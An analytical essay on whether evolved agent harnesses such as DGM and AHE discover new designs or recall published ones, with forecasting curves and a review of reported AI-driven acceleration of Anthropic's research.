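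People pay to evolve a harness once and can then use it on any number of new tasks, whereas making five attempts costs five times as much on every task. This is an advantage for evolution only if the improvements carry over to new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose among them, and measuring the result on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few tasks, a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as DGM's would have been obvious.

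Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for such a leap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve, so they turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal for itself. They started from VISTA, a harness people had designed for these games, and let the agent change different parts of it during play. The scores, averaged over 25 games, compare the agent's use of moves with a human baseline.

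| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory, as in the original VISTA | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic actions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

This is the best evidence that self-improving agents are not limited to matching published designs. With the same model and the same limit on moves, the agents clearly outperformed the version of VISTA that its designers built. They wrote tools to compare successive screens and to mark routes, and in several games these tools led to solutions that no other version found. The models can't have recalled much about unfamiliar games, so much of the improvement must have come from trial and feedback.

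This open-endedness is still limited. Each agent adapted its harness to one game, and nobody expected the result to work elsewhere. Comparing successive images is an old technique, although it was new to the harness. VISTA's designers also reported perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so a more elaborate harness could not improve the scores there.

### Gains that come with losses

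An agent's average success rate can rise even as it loses the ability to solve many tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their seeds. The agents covered every combination of four evolution methods (including AHE and HyperAgents), two harnesses and two benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 banking tasks). Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 and attempted each task eight times. The paper defined reliability as the average success rate and coverage as the share of tasks an agent solved at least once.

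Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 agents and coverage in 10. Every agent solved some tasks that its seed never had and failed every attempt at some that its seed had solved. One agent's reliability on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks. Its coverage rose by three tasks, so it must have gained 13.

Some of this turnover would occur without any change to the harness. An agent that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If the same agent took the test twice, with eight attempts each time, it would appear to lose that task about a quarter of the time and to gain it another quarter of the time. The finding that every agent lost at least one task is therefore less serious than it sounds. But it still means that a higher score isn't proof that an agent has kept its old abilities and added new ones, as the image of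 accumulating stepping stones implies.

The same study offers some support for searching through stepping stones. When Wang, Wang and colleagues produced new versions from several agents in each of four groups, the highest-scoring agent in a group never gave the largest average improvement. This is a reason to keep weaker agents, as DGM and HGM do. But changes that helped by themselves sometimes lost their value in combination, so collecting many useful changes doesn't guarantee a steady supply of better harnesses. Eight of the 11 agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt.

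The evidence on new tasks is more favourable than that from the experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Reliability on tasks outside the search improved in 10 of the 16 cases, including seven of the eight that used AHE or HyperAgents. Longer runs may explain part of the difference. AHE had only five rounds in their experiment, while its best agents on Terminal-Bench 2 came from generations 18 and 20.

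The way a search chooses its edits also affects how well the gains transfer. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *RRSI* that four earlier methods, including AHE and Meta-Harness, kept little of their improvement on other benchmarks, and that several evolved harnesses ended up worse than the seed. Their own method limits the number of edits in each proposal, rejects those that refer to particular tasks, and removes components that bring no measurable benefit. A harness evolved this way on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the search. These restrictions favour mechanisms that work in many settings, which people are more likely to have published already. A search that improves transfer this way may therefore produce fewer features that an informed observer would find new.

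## What the answer means for forecasts

DGM's score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points in 80 iterations. A forecaster who extrapolates that rise assumes that whatever caused it will keep working. If the search discovers new designs, more iterations should bring more of them. But if the model is recalling designs that people have published, the gains should shrink once the harness contains the best ones.

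A feature adds the same gain whatever its source, so both processes can produce the same curve up to the published frontier, which is the best score any published harness reaches with the same model. The curves would have to separate only above that frontier, and DGM stopped just short of OpenHands's 51%.

### Four curves through the same two points

A simple illustration shows how large a forecaster's error could be. It borrows DGM's start and end points but is not a fit to its data. Suppose that a run starts at 20% and approaches a ceiling C, and that each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. The score after t steps is

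S(t) = C − (C − 20) e^(−kt)

If the ceiling is 51%, a run that reaches 50% after 80 steps has shrunk its gap to the ceiling from 31 points to 1, so k is about 0.043. The next 80 steps shrink the gap by the same factor, which adds only about one more point. A straight line through the same two scores adds another 30 points. The table also includes a higher ceiling and a curve that compounds at a constant rate.

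| Assumption | Start | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 51% | 20% | 45% | 50% | 51% |
| Ceiling of 80% | 20% | 38% | 50% | 65% |
| Straight line | 20% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Compound growth | 20% | 32% | 50% | 125% |

Scores can't exceed 100%, so neither the curve that predicts 125% nor the straight line, which would pass 100% at about step 213, can continue for long. The scores at step 40 would identify the curve with the low ceiling but could hardly separate the other three, because a single score has a standard error of about three points on 200 tasks and about six on 60. Running another 80 steps would distinguish the curves far better, but it would double the cost of the run.

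Even a curve that flattens doesn't prove that the ideas came from recall. The best score so far rises only when a try sets a new record, and records become rarer in a series of independent tries because the nth try has only a 1-in-n chance of beating all the earlier ones. The first 80 tries produce about five records on average, and the next 80 produce 0.7. DGM's tries build on one another, so its progress needn't slow this much, but a search could still appear to stall with plenty left to discover.

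The lack of flattening is also weak evidence against an S-curve. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that current AI trends will turn out to be S-curves, because no flattening is visible so far. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, when a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90% of the initial rate, although it has little more than three doublings left. A forecaster would have trouble seeing that 10% drop in noisy data.

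Forecasters can at least compare several curves instead of choosing one in advance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This method helps rule out curves that fit only past data, but it can't detect a frontier that no data point has reached yet.

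### The pace that each view implies

On the recall view, harnesses improve as fast as people publish better ones and new models learn about them. A model's reliable knowledge ends well before its release, about eight months before for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that can search the web avoid most of this delay, but they still depend on people to publish, so progress would slow if developers kept their best harnesses secret.

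If search produces the improvements, their pace depends on the budget for trials and the quality of the scoring. When trials are independent, each new best score takes about 2.7 times as many trials in total as the one before, so steady improvement needs an exponentially growing budget. Building on inherited code can make the search much more efficient. But smaller gains are harder to measure, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks.

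Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a self-improving program from the 1980s, shows why the source of the scores matters. It stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could change and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. A faster computer would have produced more rules, but a person would still have had to judge them. DGM has automated this judging for coding tasks, and forecasters have to consider whether anyone can do the same for other kinds of research.

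If the task leaves few alternatives, gains from better harnesses stop once an agent has the tools it needs, while gains from better models may continue. The results with Gemini models mostly fit this pattern. A forecaster who holds this view should follow model progress and pay little attention to harness curves. New kinds of tasks could still make room for better harnesses, as the visual games of ARC-AGI-3 did.

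### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Progress in AI models depends on research, and AI now does part of it. The most detailed outside study of how much this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

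Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

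However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

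Outside forecasters could hardly have seen the acceleration themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models' scores alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when scores from Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern if people and models make much of their progress by applying methods they have read about. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether Anthropic's improvements came from known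 methods or new ones.

Anthropic's position changed within a few months. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, when progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models hadn't reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reports.

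On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The decision is therefore partly a forecast that depends on the acceleration continuing.

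### Known work and new ideas

A benchmark index measures the results of research, so it would rise by the same amount whether a team invented a new training method or got an old one to work. Forecasters who want to know which is happening need to look at what AI contributes to the research itself.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most systematic attempt to measure that contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each one on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working fully on its own).

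At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at this level or higher in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where AI would also identify the problem and decide what to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

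The index measures how much of their existing work people hand over to Claude, not how fast that work goes or whether the results are original. Anthropic built the index's task list from tasks its staff already had, so a new line of research wouldn't appear until someone had worked on it and Anthropic had updated the list.

OpenAI's goals follow a similar division between known kinds of work and more independent research. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an automated research intern, which handles well-defined tasks while people choose the research priorities. It hopes to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

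Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing results is valuable to researchers, but it doesn't require new ideas.

One of Anthropic's measurements comes closer to testing research judgement. According to the aggregator gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with those of the human researchers. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing good next steps is an important part of research, but a good next step may be a standard one that the model has read about many times, and the model didn't have to choose the project.

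None of these measurements counts new ideas. A direct count would list the improvements that went into each model, record whether a person or an AI proposed them, and check whether anyone had published them before. The closest public evidence is METR's judgement, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

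### Whether recall is enough for fast progress

A forecaster could reply that AI research can go much faster without many original ideas from AI. Researchers spend much of their time writing code, fixing bugs, running experiments and adapting published methods, and a model that recalls these methods well can help with all of this. METR's findings support this reply, since Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people who stayed in control. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

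How far recall could go depends on how much of the work it covers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, offers a way to estimate this. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour.

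Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

Now suppose that 80% of research labour applies known methods, that AI makes this part 12 times as fast, and that new ideas take up the other 20% and get no faster. Researchers then complete the same mix of work

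1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75

times as fast. In the simple model, algorithms advance about 1.9 times as fast and the models improve about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did the known work instantly, the models would improve only 1.6 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the new ideas.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the dispute depends on the share of research labour that AI can't speed up. Recall alone could speed up research substantially, but a doubling in this example would require that share to be at most a ninth. Either finding new ideas must already take very little of researchers' time, or AI must help with that too.

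The twelvefold figure is also weak evidence. It comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier review found that a previous staff survey at Anthropic provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a separate survey, METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. People may use AI to quickly do extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped as unimportant, so their work can speed up far more than its value increases.

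People already limit the pace in another way. According to Anthropic's figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, including instructions, decisions and approvals. Much of this waiting may be unrelated to new ideas, and Anthropic could reduce it by letting agents make more routine decisions themselves. Removing the remaining delays would require agents that people trust to decide what is worth trying.

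Known methods might also run short. Researchers have a stock of published ideas that they haven't yet tried at scale, and AI lets them work through it faster. If few new ideas replaced the ones they used, progress would eventually slow, much as a harness run would slow once it had used the published ideas. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this stock is. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.
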